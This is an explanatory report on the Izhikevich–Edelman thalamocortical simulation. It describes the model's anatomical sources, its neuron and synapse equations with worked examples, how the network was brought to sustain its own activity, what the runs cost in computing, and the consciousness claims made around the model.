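# The Izhikevich–Edelman thalamocortical model: its construction, its spontaneous activity and whether it meets criteria for consciousness

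## What the model is and why it was built

The Izhikevich–Edelman thalamocortical model is a computer simulation of two parts of the mammalian brain, the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, in which every nerve cell has its own voltage and fires its own pulses. Its makers, Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, worked at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. Izhikevich specialized in nonlinear dynamical systems, a branch of mathematics. Edelman, the Institute's director, was a physician and cell biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the structure of antibodies. He later devoted himself to the problem of consciousness (Kruglinski, 2009, *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*).

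The model has one million neurons of 22 basic types and almost half a billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. Izhikevich and Edelman describe it in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008). They took its overall shape and long-distance wiring from a scan of a human brain, its local circuits from reconstructed cells from the visual cortex of cats, and the firing behaviour of its single cells from recordings of rat neurons. The finished network could stay active without outside input. It also produced rhythms and travelling waves that they had not built in and that they likened to recordings from living brains.

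### Neurons, cortex and thalamus

A neuron, or nerve cell, maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When signals from other cells shift that voltage far enough, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential. In Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013), Izhikevich explained that neurons are mostly quiet for long periods and then fire one pulse or a burst of them.

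The spike travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to a synapse, a microscopic gap between two cells. There it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which raises the voltage of the receiving cell if the synapse is excitatory and lowers it if the synapse is inhibitory. A single input seldom makes the receiving cell fire. *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (Friedman, 2009) explains that enough inputs must arrive within a very short time. Many arrive on the cell's dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, a property called plasticity, which neuroscientists usually regard as the basis of learning.

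The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet on the outside of the brain. It has six layers, numbered from the surface inward, which differ in the cells they contain and in where those cells send their axons. The most important excitatory cells are pyramidal neurons. Many of them have a long dendrite that rises towards the surface and an axon that may run to a distant part of the cortex. Bundles of these long axons make up the white matter beneath the sheet.

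The thalamus lies in the middle of the brain and exchanges signals with the cortex. Some of its cell groups, the specific nuclei, project to restricted targets in the cortex, while the nonspecific nuclei project diffusely. The thalamus, the cortex and the connections between and within them form the thalamocortical system. Friedman writes that the thalamus drives the cortex into and out of sleep and through different levels of alertness, and that a vegetative state results when communication between the two breaks down.

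Nobody can record every spike in a living brain, so researchers rely on signals that combine the activity of many cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the combined electrical activity of large areas of cortex. A local field potential is the voltage that a fine electrode measures inside the tissue, and it reflects the activity of nearby neurons. Both can follow rhythms of many cycles per second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity and take seconds. In a simulation, researchers can record every spike and use the spikes to estimate what each instrument would have measured. This allowed Izhikevich and Edelman to compare their model with human data.

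### Earlier models at the Neurosciences Institute

The Neurosciences Institute called its method synthetic neural modelling. Its researchers simulated nervous systems with realistic anatomy and physiology. They usually had the simulation control a robot, because they believed that the functions of a nervous system arise only through a body that acts in the world. One robot, Darwin VII, roamed a small area and picked up blocks with stripes or spots. It "tasted" the blocks by sensing their electrical conductance, and its designers had chosen to reward high conductance. Friedman reports that it learned to take only blocks with the pattern that went with high conductance. The 2008 model has no body or senses, so by the Institute's own principle it lacks something that a working brain needs.

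The Institute had also built earlier thalamocortical models. Lumer, Edelman and Tononi published one in 1997, and Izhikevich, Gally and Edelman followed in 2004 with a network of 100,000 spiking neurons. Researchers at the Institute later applied for supercomputer time, and in their application, listed in the grants database Grantome, they called the 2004 network the most realistic they had made. It already had synapses that changed with spike timing, conduction delays, and both local and global two-way connections. The new model would add a recent catalogue of the circuits in cat cortex, a global anatomy taken from human brain imaging, neurons with several compartments (pieces of a cell with their own voltages) and the effect of dopamine on plasticity.

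The 2008 paper describes the gap more broadly, saying that detailed models of the cortex had concentrated on local circuits and left out multiple cortical regions, the connections between them, and synaptic plasticity. It cites the 1997 model and Blue Brain, Henry Markram's project in Lausanne. This would be an unfair description of the 2004 network from Edelman's group, which had plasticity, but it fits Blue Brain at the time. Markram's group had reconstructed a single column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, down to the ion channels in the cell membranes, and planned to build larger models from there. Edelman's group started from the layout of the whole system and used compact formulas that reproduce how a neuron fires without modelling each current inside it.

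*Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a later review, describes the 2008 simulation as the first attempt to reconstruct the whole cortex. That is accurate if "whole" means that every area is present. The model has far fewer neurons and synapses per square millimetre than real cortex, which Izhikevich and Edelman attribute to computational limits.

### The 2005 run

Between the 2004 and 2008 networks, Izhikevich simulated a much larger one. He wrote on his website, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, that on 27 October 2005 he finished simulating 100 billion neurons with almost one quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) synapses, and that this was the size of the human brain. The simulation was comparable to the brain in its number of neurons, but it included only a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and its thalamic nuclei, leaving out the brain's many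 other parts.

One second of simulated activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, more than four million times slower than real time. TCU 360, a student news outlet that covered a lecture by Izhikevich, gives the same figures and adds that the machines processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data. Izhikevich reported alpha and gamma rhythms, along with moving clusters of neurons in states of high or low activity. In the 2008 model, alpha rhythms run at about 10 cycles per second and gamma rhythms at 40 to 50. One second contains only about ten alpha cycles, so the run could show little about rhythms and nothing about how activity develops over minutes.

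It had a more modest purpose. A description of the Institute's work that Gruber (2013) reproduces presents the run as a simpler version of the thalamocortical model then in development, with the same anatomy but no plasticity, and as a benchmark for the resources that a simulation of this size demands. (The version in development had 24 types of neuron, two more than the published one.)

The 2008 model is much smaller than the 2005 benchmark because a simulation of that size ran too slowly. In their application for supercomputer time, the researchers estimated that they needed to run at least one million neurons for an hour or more of simulated time. At the speed of the 2005 run, simulating an hour would have taken about 490 years, by this report's calculation. The published model takes about one minute to simulate one second. It has one neuron for every 100,000 in the 2005 run, and each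 neuron has just under 500 synapses on average, compared with nearly 10,000 in the earlier run. The smaller size let Izhikevich and Edelman run the model long enough for the synapses to change and then observe what the network did.

### What Izhikevich and Edelman wanted from it

In their 2008 paper, Izhikevich and Edelman aimed to understand how events in single synapses and neurons combine into the collective behaviour of a brain. A simulation allows experiments that would be physically or ethically impossible in an animal, such as changing one spike among millions and replaying everything that follows. With a more complete model, they hoped to simulate strokes and tumours, reproduce the wiring of patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, test drugs, and look for new methods of computing in how the network works.

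In the abstract of a lecture a year later, *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich (2009) promised results on lesions, strokes and tumours. The paper's title, which refers to "mammalian thalamocortical systems", is more accurate than the lecture's, because only the model's geometry and long-distance wiring come from a human.

Izhikevich and Edelman mention consciousness twice in the paper, both times in the discussion at the end. They explain that they started with the thalamocortical system because it is necessary for human consciousness, though something can be necessary for consciousness without being enough for it. They also hope that reproducing the system's global anatomy may eventually let researchers test hypotheses about how "discriminatory perception and consciousness arise". They never claim in the paper that the simulation was conscious.

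They had reason to be cautious, since by their own account they were still calibrating the model and had not yet established how closely its responses to input matched those of a real cortex. When the Institute's researchers applied for supercomputer time, the only ongoing activity they had simulated was that of sleep, and they listed how millions of neurons give rise to consciousness among the things neuroscience did not understand. Edelman went further in public, telling Discover that the device had properties "necessary to the idea of a conscious artifact", but this is still not a claim that it was conscious.

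Edelman's theory and the research around it offer more definite properties to look for in a model. Reentry is his term for ongoing two-way signalling between brain areas along many parallel reciprocal fibres. A dynamic core, as he and Giulio Tononi used the phrase, is a changing group of neurons that acts as a unit over fractions of a second but can take on a very large number of different states. Thalamocortical criteria are tests of whether the cortex and thalamus interact, and produce electrical activity, as they do in a conscious brain. Izhikevich and Edelman reported in detail what their network did when they left it to itself, but they did not test whether that activity met any of these standards.

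## Building the model: anatomy, neurons, dendrites and synapses

Izhikevich and Edelman built their network from the largest scale to the smallest, starting with the cortical surface and its long fibres, then adding local circuits, single cells, dendrites and synapses. At every stage they had to balance biological detail against what a cluster of 60 processors could run, and several of their shortcuts limit what one can conclude from the network's activity.

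### The cortical sheet and its long fibres

Diffusion tensor imaging (DTI) is an MRI method that infers the paths of nerve-fibre bundles from the movement of water, which moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it. The scanner measures this movement in many directions at each point in the brain, and software summarizes the measurements as a tensor, which one can picture as an ellipsoid. Where the ellipsoid is long and thin, its long axis probably follows the fibres. A tracking program starts at a seed point, takes a small step along the long axis, finds the direction at the new point and repeats this to trace a path through the white matter. Izhikevich and Edelman used an algorithm called TensorLine, which uses the whole ellipsoid and can therefore continue through places where no single direction stands out.

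Izhikevich and Edelman had two scans, one of Izhikevich's own brain and one from Gordon Kindlmann at the University of Utah and Andrew Alexander at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They placed the cell bodies on the cortical surface using coordinates from the images, so the model has the ridges and grooves of a human brain and contains every cortical area. The tracts determined which neurons in one area sent axons to which neurons in another. Anatomists know the wiring of some animal brains in finer detail because they can inject a tracer into the tissue and follow it along the axons. They cannot do this in living people, so diffusion tensor imaging (DTI) was the practical way to obtain long-distance connections for a whole human brain.

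The method has coarse resolution, and Izhikevich and Edelman acknowledge that they inevitably missed small bundles. Eight years later, *Clarifying Human White Matter* (Wandell, 2016) still described the identification of the major tracts as a result of recent progress in MRI. The model therefore includes the brain's main tracts but lacks an unknown share of the smaller ones.

DTI also cannot show which way a fibre carries signals. Water moves equally easily in both directions along an axon, so a tract between two areas looks the same whether its axons run one way, the other, or both. The modeller has to supply the direction, which matters for whether the model has reentry. DTI does not show which cortical layer a fibre begins or ends in either, even though a signal arriving in layer 1 reaches different cells, and different parts of cells, from one arriving in layer 4.

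The model's million neurons would have a density of only about five per square millimetre if they were spread over a human-sized cortex of about 2,000 square centimetres. Izhikevich and Edelman raised the density by dividing all lengths by four while preserving relative distances, which left a cortex 40 millimetres in diameter. This reduced the area sixteenfold, to about 125 square centimetres, and raised the density to about 80 neurons per square millimetre. These densities are calculated from the published totals and count the thalamic cells as if they lay in the cortex, so the real figure for the model's cortex is slightly lower.

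The stated aim was a density that "approached that of animal cortices", but the model's density is far lower. A common estimate of 16 billion neurons in the human cortex gives about 80,000 per square millimetre, a thousand times the density of the model. Each model neuron also has just under 500 synapses, whereas a cortical pyramidal cell typically has several thousand, so each synapse makes up a larger share of the model neuron's input.

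Signals take time to travel along an axon, and their order of arrival affects both whether a neuron fires and how its synapses change. Izhikevich and Edelman set each delay by the length of the fibre, up to a maximum of 20 milliseconds. At that maximum, a fibre as long as the model cortex is wide would conduct at 2 metres per second, and the same fibre in a full-sized brain would conduct at 8 metres per second. In living tissue, thick axons conduct faster than thin ones, and a fatty coating called myelin also increases speed, so two fibres of the same length can deliver their signals at quite different times. Rockland and Rushmore, in *Cortical white matter*, object more generally to treating axons as "passive cables or wires", since axons have their own internal organization and take part in several processes. The model's delays are plausible in size, but they lack the variety that differences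 in thickness and myelin would produce.

### One local circuit for every area

The scans did not show how neurons connect within a patch of cortex, and hardly any such data existed for people, so Izhikevich and Edelman used data from cats. Tom Binzegger, Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin in Zurich had reconstructed neurons from area 17, the cat's primary visual cortex, and used them to make a quantitative map of its circuit. The three supplied their data files, and Izhikevich and Edelman adopted their names for the cell types.

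In the name "p5(L2/3)", p stands for pyramidal cell, 5 is the layer that holds the cell body, and L2/3 are the layers its axon mainly targets. Spiny stellate cells (ss) are star-shaped excitatory neurons in layer 4. Basket cells (b) are inhibitory neurons that make many of their synapses on and around the cell bodies of other neurons. The non-basket group (nb) combines several other kinds of inhibitory cell. The model has 22 cell types in total, including five in the thalamus.

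| Group | Types | Firing behaviour or role |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory cortical cells (8) | Pyramidal: p2/3, p4, p5(L2/3) and p5(L5/6), p6(L4) and p6(L5/6). Spiny stellate: ss4(L4) and ss4(L2/3) | Regular spiking: firing slows under a constant input. Some cells fire bursts when their dendrites receive strong input |
| Basket cells (4) | b2/3, b4, b5, b6 | Fast spiking: high rates with little slowing |
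| Non-basket inhibitory cells (5) | nb1, nb2/3, nb4, nb5, nb6 | Late spiking in layer 1: a long delay before the first spike. Low-threshold spiking elsewhere: cells can fire on release from inhibition |
| Thalamocortical cells (2) | TCs, TCn | Excitatory cells of the specific and nonspecific nuclei |
| Thalamic inhibitory cells (3) | TIs, TIn, RTN | Local inhibitory cells of the two kinds of nuclei, and cells of the reticular nucleus, an inhibitory layer around much of the thalamus |

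Izhikevich and Edelman gave every area essentially the same circuit, although real areas differ. The primary visual cortex has a thick layer 4, where input from the thalamus arrives, while in the primary motor cortex that layer is so thin that anatomists long described it as absent. The model's frontal and motor regions therefore have human positions and long-distance wiring but the internal circuit of a cat's visual cortex. One advantage of this uniformity is that if two regions of the model behave differently, a difference in their local circuits cannot be the cause.

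The model distinguishes specific from nonspecific thalamic nuclei, but Izhikevich and Edelman based the axons and projection patterns of all its thalamic neurons on those of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. This template is reasonable for specific nuclei but doubtful for nonspecific ones, whose cells project diffusely.

Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, simulated the diffusely projecting thalamic neurons known as matrix cells. They arranged 90 pairs of cortical neurons in a ring, each with one excitatory cell from layer 5 and one inhibitory cell. Each matrix cell received input from nine excitatory cells and sent its output back to their uppermost dendrites, in layer 1. In their simulation, this loop determined whether the cortical cells fired single spikes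 or bursts. Because Izhikevich and Edelman used geniculate axons for every thalamic nucleus, the nonspecific cells in their model may not be able to play this role.

Apart from the thalamus, Izhikevich and Edelman left out the brain beneath the cortex, but they simulated the chemical influence of two brainstem systems, a dopamine system that signals reward and an acetylcholine system that activates the cortex. They also left out development, except that activity fine-tuned existing connections.

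Other modellers have included more biological detail but covered less of the brain. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (2022) describes a new implementation of the rat circuit that Markram's Blue Brain Project released in 2015, and gives that circuit's size as just over 31,000 neurons of 207 types, with 37 million synapses. The circuit has about 1,200 synapses per neuron, more than twice as many as the 2008 model, and nine times as many cell types. But it covers only a small piece of one cortical area, so it cannot be used to study how distant areas affect one another.

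### Two equations for a neuron

A neuron's voltage changes as charged atoms pass through channels in its membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this process in the giant axon of the squid with four differential equations, one for the voltage and three for the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. Models in their style remain the reference for work on ion channels, but every further kind of channel adds equations of its own, and *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* puts the number of known kinds at more than 300. Izhikevich and Edelman had tens of millions of compartments to simulate, with time steps of less than a millisecond. For each compartment they used a pair of equations that Izhikevich had devised:

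C dv/dt = k(v − v<sub>r</sub>)(v − v<sub>t</sub>) − u + I

du/dt = a[b(v − v<sub>r</sub>) − u]

When v reaches v<sub>peak</sub>, the neuron has fired a spike, and the program applies a reset rule that sets v to c and adds d to u.

*Simple Models*, a chapter of Izhikevich's textbook *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience* (2007), contains a set of parameter values for a regular spiking pyramidal cell. These are a convenient example, though the 2008 model has its own values for each type of neuron.

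| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Voltage across the membrane | Varies (mV) |
| u | Recovery current, the combined effect of slow currents that oppose or assist firing | Varies (pA) |
| I | Current from synapses and neighbouring compartments | Varies (pA) |
| C | Capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount | 100 pF |
| v<sub>r</sub> | Resting voltage | −60 mV |
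| v<sub>t</sub> | Instantaneous threshold: a sudden jump above it leads to a spike | −40 mV |
| k | Strength of the voltage-dependent current | 0.7 |
| a | Speed at which u responds | 0.03 per ms |
| b | Size and direction of u's response to voltage | −2 |
| v<sub>peak</sub> | Top of the spike | +35 mV |
| c | Voltage immediately after a spike | −50 mV |
| d | Amount that each spike adds to u | 100 pA |

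Between −60 and −40 millivolts, the product k(v − v<sub>r</sub>)(v − v<sub>t</sub>) is negative, because one bracket is positive and the other negative, and it pulls the voltage back towards rest. Above −40 both brackets are positive, and the product pushes the voltage up faster as it rises, which produces the steep climb of a spike. The variable u changes more slowly. If b is negative, u falls as the voltage rises, and because the first equation subtracts u, this brings the cell closer to firing. Adding d to u after each spike has the opposite effect.

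One can work out by hand how much steady current this cell needs before it can no longer rest. At rest nothing changes, so both equations equal zero. The second then gives u = −2(v + 60). Writing x for v + 60, the distance above the resting voltage, and putting u into the first equation gives:

0.7x² − 12x + I = 0

With no current, the equation has two solutions, x = 0 and x ≈ 17.1. The first is the resting state at −60 millivolts. The second, near −43 millivolts, is an unstable equilibrium, so the voltage moves away from it if disturbed in either direction. A steady current of 40 picoamperes brings the points closer together, to about −55.5 and −47.4 millivolts. The two points meet at about −51.4 millivolts when 12² = 4 × 0.7 × I, which gives I ≈ 51.4 picoamperes. Above that current the equation has no real solution, so the voltage cannot settle and instead rises to a spike, resets and rises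 again.

This agrees with *Simple Models*, where Izhikevich chose the values so that the cell needs a current of at least about 50 picoamperes to fire, and drew the resting state disappearing at 52. The example also shows why he insists that v<sub>peak</sub> is not a threshold. The voltage from which a cell will go on to fire depends on the current it is receiving and on its recent history, as in a real neuron.

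With a steady current of 70 picoamperes, the cell fires, its voltage returns to −50 millivolts and u rises by 100. If u was near zero before the spike, the right-hand side of the first equation is −70 − 100 + 70, or −100, and dividing by the capacitance gives a fall of 1 millivolt per millisecond. The voltage dips, then climbs towards the next spike as u decays with a time constant of about 33 milliseconds. If u has not decayed completely by that spike, the following interval is longer, which is how the equations produce the gradual slowing of a regular spiking neuron.

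Izhikevich argues that his equations are about as simple as they can be. Izhikevich (2004) had compared spiking models for use in large cortical simulations and listed 20 features of how biological neurons respond to simple pulses of current. In *Simple Models* he shows his equations reproducing 20 such behaviours with a single nonlinear term, v². Without that term, the model cannot generate the upstroke of a spike, and the modeller has to draw it in afterwards. The model also needs the variable u to fire bursts. The integrate-and-fire model, in which a cell adds up its input and counts as having fired at a fixed threshold, requires less computation but can generate neither upstrokes nor bursts.

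The equations fit real cells well but not completely. When Izhikevich compared a simulated spike with one from a pyramidal neuron, the real spike rose more sharply and fell more smoothly. He considered the smoother fall a minor difference because it does not affect whether or when the cell fires. Fast spiking cells were a larger problem. He wrote that he could not use this form of the equations for them because they seem to be close to a transition into oscillation, yet do not fire when released from inhibition. The basket cells in the 2008 model are fast spiking, so simulating them requires either changing the recovery equation or accepting some wrong responses.

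A model can also match a cell's firing well without identifying the properties of its membrane. *A Dendritic Mechanism for Decoding Traveling Waves* describes a later model that took its equations for the cell body from Izhikevich and Edelman. Its values for a pyramidal cell include k = 4, b = 10 and d = 800, and by the same algebra the cell loses its resting state at roughly 500 picoamperes, ten times the current in the textbook example. Each set of values imitates the recordings that its makers chose. None of the parameters stands for a particular ion channel, which complicates Izhikevich and Edelman's hope of simulating drugs. A pharmacologist who knows that a compound blocks a certain potassium channel would still have to find out how the block alters the firing of each type of cell before changing the model's parameters.

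### Dendrites with their own voltages

Izhikevich and Edelman divided each neuron into compartments because, if a neuron had only one voltage, an input near the tip of a dendrite would affect it as much as one on the cell body. Each neuron has one compartment for the cell body and others for the dendrites, with at least one for each cortical layer its ascending dendrite passes through. A layer 5 pyramidal cell can therefore receive one set of signals in layer 1 and another in layer 5 without immediately mixing them.

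The program set the number of compartments in each neuron as it built the network, allowing at most 40 synapses per compartment. With nearly 500 synapses per neuron, this implies an average of at least about 12 compartments per neuron, which is consistent with the published total of "tens of millions" of compartments for a million neurons.

Each compartment has its own copy of the two equations, and current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages. In a two-compartment example in *Simple Models*, Izhikevich adds the term 50(v<sub>d</sub> − v) to the equation for the cell body, where v<sub>d</sub> is the dendrite's voltage and v is the cell body's. If the dendrite's voltage is 10 millivolts higher, the term supplies 500 picoamperes to the cell body. If it is lower, the term is negative and current flows out of the cell body.

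In the 2008 model, a spike that arrives at one excitatory synapse usually raises the voltage of its own compartment by less than 10 millivolts, and less than 1 millivolt of that reaches the cell body. The textbook cell above needs a sudden rise of 20 millivolts to fire from rest, so if such inputs added up at the cell body, it would take more than 20 of them at once to make it fire.

Three or four full-strength synapses active together in the same compartment can set off a spike in the dendrite itself. This dendritic spike can travel to the cell body and make it fire once or in a burst. Background excitation and inhibition can make each step easier or harder. The same number of inputs has less effect when spread over different compartments.

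Spikes can also spread from the cell body back into the dendrites and trigger dendritic spikes there. In *Simple Models*, Izhikevich explains how this can cause a burst. The dendritic spike is slower than the spike that triggered it, so it is still raising the cell body's voltage after the first spike has ended. If the voltage rises far enough, the cell body fires again. Neuroscientists call this exchange dendritic-somatic ping-pong. It lets a regular spiking cell produce bursts without any change to the parameters of its cell body.

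Twelve or more compartments is a moderate level of detail. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes a simulation of one layer 4 spiny stellate cell with 360 compartments, none longer than 21 micrometres, and Hodgkin–Huxley-style channels. A large dendritic tree may need more than 1,000 compartments, according to *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants*. *Evolving Simple Models of Diverse Intrinsic Dynamics in Hippocampal Neuron Types* reports multi-compartment versions of Izhikevich's neuron with at most four compartments and no branches. These models were kept simple because each extra compartment added ten parameters, which made fitting harder.

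At that rate, 12 compartments would mean about 120 parameters for each type of cell, and few recordings could determine so many. Even in his two-compartment example, Izhikevich lacked the measurements he needed for the dendrite. He fed a recorded voltage from the cell body into the model dendrite and adjusted the parameters until the simulated dendritic spike resembled the recorded one. Experiments on real cells provide good support for the broad behaviour of the dendrites in the 2008 model, but the exact strength of a dendritic spike in a given compartment is much less certain. Anyone rebuilding the model would also need to know how the branches are arranged.

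Experiments in mice since 2008 suggest that input from the matrix cells of the thalamus controls whether the upper dendrites and cell body of a layer 5 cell can affect each other. Whyte and colleagues built this into their model's layer 5 cells, which have only two compartments. The chance that a signal passes between the two rises with the thalamic input, and a long-lasting calcium signal in the upper compartment can switch the cell body from single spikes to bursts. Izhikevich and Edelman included active dendrites and a thalamus, but they describe only a general influence of background activity on how signals travel within a cell.

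### Synapses that change in milliseconds and minutes

Part of the input current I in each compartment comes from its synapses. Izhikevich and Edelman calculated this part as the sum of four currents, each named after a type of receptor, a protein on the receiving cell that responds to the transmitter. AMPA and NMDA receptors respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. The AMPA current lasts a few milliseconds. The NMDA current lasts much longer and flows well only if the compartment's voltage is already raised, for example by other inputs that have just arrived. GABA<sub>A</sub> and GABA<sub>B</sub> receptors respond to GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, and produce a fast and a slow inhibitory current respectively. A single spike can therefore affect its target over several time scales.

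The strength of a real synapse also depends on how recently it was active. Some synapses weaken over a rapid series of spikes, for instance because they run short of transmitter, and others grow stronger. The change wears off within hundreds of milliseconds. Neuroscientists call the weakening short-term depression and the strengthening short-term facilitation. Izhikevich and Edelman represented both with one number per synapse, x, which multiplies its strength:

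dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ<sub>x</sub>

Each time the sending neuron fires, the program replaces x with px. Between spikes, x returns to 1 with time constant τ<sub>x</sub>. Values of p below 1 produce depression, and values above 1 produce facilitation.

In an illustrative example, p is 0.6, the time constant is 100 milliseconds and three spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart. The example assumes that each spike acts with the value x had just before it. The first spike arrives at full strength, x = 1, and lowers x to 0.6. Over the next 20 milliseconds x recovers to 0.67, which is the strength of the second spike. That spike lowers x to 0.40, and x recovers to 0.51 by the third spike, which therefore has about half the effect of the first. After a pause of 200 milliseconds, x is back at about 0.9. With p = 1.5 and the same timing, the three strengths are 1, 1.41 and 1.91.

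This simple design was chosen to save memory. The cluster's 60 processors had 1.5 gigabytes each, or 90 gigabytes in all. That is roughly 180 bytes for each of the almost half a billion synapses, and the compartments had to share the same memory. Because the equation is so simple, it puts no limit on facilitation. With p = 1.5 and a time constant of 100 milliseconds, x would keep growing in any neuron that kept firing faster than about 25 times per second. A modeller has to choose values that prevent this at the rates the cells actually reach, or add a ceiling.

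Lasting changes in synaptic strength follow a different rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). In its usual form, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weaker if it fires shortly after. The rule therefore strengthens inputs that may have helped to cause a spike and weakens those that arrived too late to do so. Experiments have shown this effect in pairs of cortical neurons and in cultured cells from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

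Izhikevich and Edelman's only change to the rule was to compare the timing of the sending neuron's spike with that of the spike in the dendritic compartment that holds the synapse, whether or not the receiving neuron as a whole had fired. They call this dendritic STDP. Since a compartment can fire independently of the cell body, a synapse can gain or lose strength while the receiving neuron stays silent. Suppose four synapses in one compartment are active together and set off a dendritic spike that fades before it reaches the cell body. All four become stronger because they were active just before the compartment fired, and next time they may need less additional input to trigger a dendritic spike. A fifth synapse, on another branch of the same neuron, does not change. The rule thus tends to strengthen groups of neighbouring inputs that arrive together, which are also the inputs best able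 to make the neuron fire.

The strength does not change at the moment of the spikes. Izhikevich and Edelman used a form of the rule that Izhikevich had published in 2007, in which the change develops slowly and dopamine controls its rate. Each synapse has a temporary tag, e, as well as its strength, w:

dw/dt = De

de/dt = −e/τ<sub>e</sub>, plus a jump after each pair of spikes

D is the concentration of dopamine. The jump is positive if the sending neuron fired first and negative if the compartment did, and it is smaller when the two spikes are further apart. The tag then fades with the time constant τ<sub>e</sub>. If τ<sub>e</sub> is one second, the tag has 37 per cent of its original size one second after the spikes, and dopamine released then can still turn it into a lasting change. Izhikevich had devised the scheme to explain how an animal can learn from a reward that comes seconds after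 the neural activity that led to it. The 2008 paper reports no experiment in which the network's activity led to a reward, so in the published runs dopamine affected only how fast the synapses changed.

In the model, only excitatory synapses learn through STDP. Izhikevich and Edelman kept the long-term strength of every GABA synapse fixed, so inhibitory synapses could not strengthen or weaken to match lasting changes in excitation. The gradual adjustment of excitatory synapses later allowed the network's activity to continue without outside input.

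## Getting the network to stay active without input

The neurons in a newly built network of this kind fire only when they receive current from synapses, and the synapses act only when other neurons fire. A network that starts without any spikes therefore stays silent. Izhikevich and Edelman first tried to start theirs by making a few randomly chosen neurons fire at time zero. The activity always died out, within the first second according to the text of their paper and within the first few seconds according to a figure caption. Using more initial spikes, different initial synaptic strengths or a larger network, of up to ten million neurons, did not prevent this.

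Such a test needs only a few seconds of model time, which presumably made it practical at ten times the usual size. The ten-million-neuron result therefore applies only to a network whose synapses had almost no time to change.

### Half an hour of random input

In living tissue, a synapse occasionally releases a little transmitter even when no spike has arrived. This causes a small voltage change in the receiving cell, called a miniature postsynaptic potential, or "mini". Researchers have recorded minis in brain slices and in live animals, and some think they supply the steady random input that keeps a network from falling silent. Izhikevich and Edelman gave every synapse an average of one mini per second, at random times. Each neuron had just under 500 synapses, so it received up to 500 minis per second, or about one every two milliseconds.

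One mini per second at each synapse is a lot of input. When the network later ran without minis, most of its neurons fired only two or three times per second, so a typical synapse delivered two or three spikes per second.

The minis ran for the first 30 minutes of model time, while STDP adjusted the excitatory synapses. If Izhikevich and Edelman turned the minis off sooner, the activity faded, but it faded more slowly the longer the minis had been on. When they turned them off after the full 30 minutes, the activity continued. They ran the model for another 30 minutes with no minis and no input, so only its own spikes drove it. They saved the network's state at the end of the hour and started most of their later simulations from it.

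### What an hour of activity cost

Simulating this first hour of activity took about 60 hours, at one minute of computing per simulated second, plus ten minutes to set up the network. The application for supercomputer time listed in Grantome gives a much longer computing time of ten days for an hour of activity in one million neurons, or four minutes per simulated second.

The application describes 30 computers with two 3-gigahertz processors each. The paper's cluster had the same number of processors, running at the same speed, and 50% more memory, so a slower machine does not obviously explain the difference. The researchers may have made the program faster in between, or simulated fewer compartments or synapses per neuron. Either way, the simulation was slow. At the application's time step of half a millisecond, the program has to update every compartment 7.2 million times to simulate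 one hour.

The researchers asked for 30,000 service units on a cluster of 1,024 computers. A service unit is usually one hour on one processor. If that was the case here, simulating one hour of model time at the ten-day rate would have used 14,400 units, so the 30,000 units would have covered about two hours of model time.

Izhikevich and Edelman reused a saved state because every experiment would otherwise have begun with two and a half days of preparation. But this means that most of their results come from a single history of random input. A different half hour of minis would have left the synapses with different strengths, and the paper does not show how much this would have changed the rhythms, waves and correlations.

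### Spikes that arrive together

Izhikevich and Edelman credit STDP with keeping the network active. They knew from earlier work that the rule favours connections that produce "time-locked but not synchronous activity", and they argue that such activity can reverberate through the network. *Polychronization* (Izhikevich, 2006) explains the idea with a small circuit. Neurons B, C and D send spikes to neuron A, which take 1, 5 and 9 milliseconds to arrive. If the three fire at the same moment, their spikes reach A at different times and have little effect. If D fires first, C fires 4 milliseconds later and B fires 4 milliseconds after C, all three spikes reach A together, 9 milliseconds after D fired, and A probably fires too.

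Neurons B, C and D can also connect to a neuron E, with delays of 8, 5 and 1 milliseconds. They then excite E if they spike in that order, at 0, 3 and 7 milliseconds. The same three neurons can thus excite different targets depending on the order and timing of their spikes.

If A's spike then coincides with others at another neuron, the activity spreads further. Izhikevich calls a set of neurons with matching connections and delays a polychronous group, from the Greek for "many" and "time". The idea builds on the older synfire chain, in which a whole layer of neurons fires at once and triggers the next layer. Brette, in *Rate vs. timing (XIII) Flavors of spike-based theories (3) Polychronization*, points out that activity spreads by the same mechanism in both, but a polychronous group has no layers and its delays differ from one connection to the next.

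STDP can create such groups from random wiring. The delays stay fixed, but STDP strengthens synapses whose delays happen to bring spikes to a neuron at the same time and make it fire.

Izhikevich, Gally and Edelman had studied this in 2004 in their network of 100,000 neurons. They stimulated it randomly and counted the groups as the synapses changed. As a control, they counted again after randomly shuffling the synaptic strengths. Shuffling preserves the number of strong and weak synapses but breaks the match between strong synapses and suitable delays. They concluded that the groups had not formed by chance. Their method required each group to have its own "anchor" neuron, so it could not find more groups than there were neurons, and Izhikevich later wrote that it had missed most of them.

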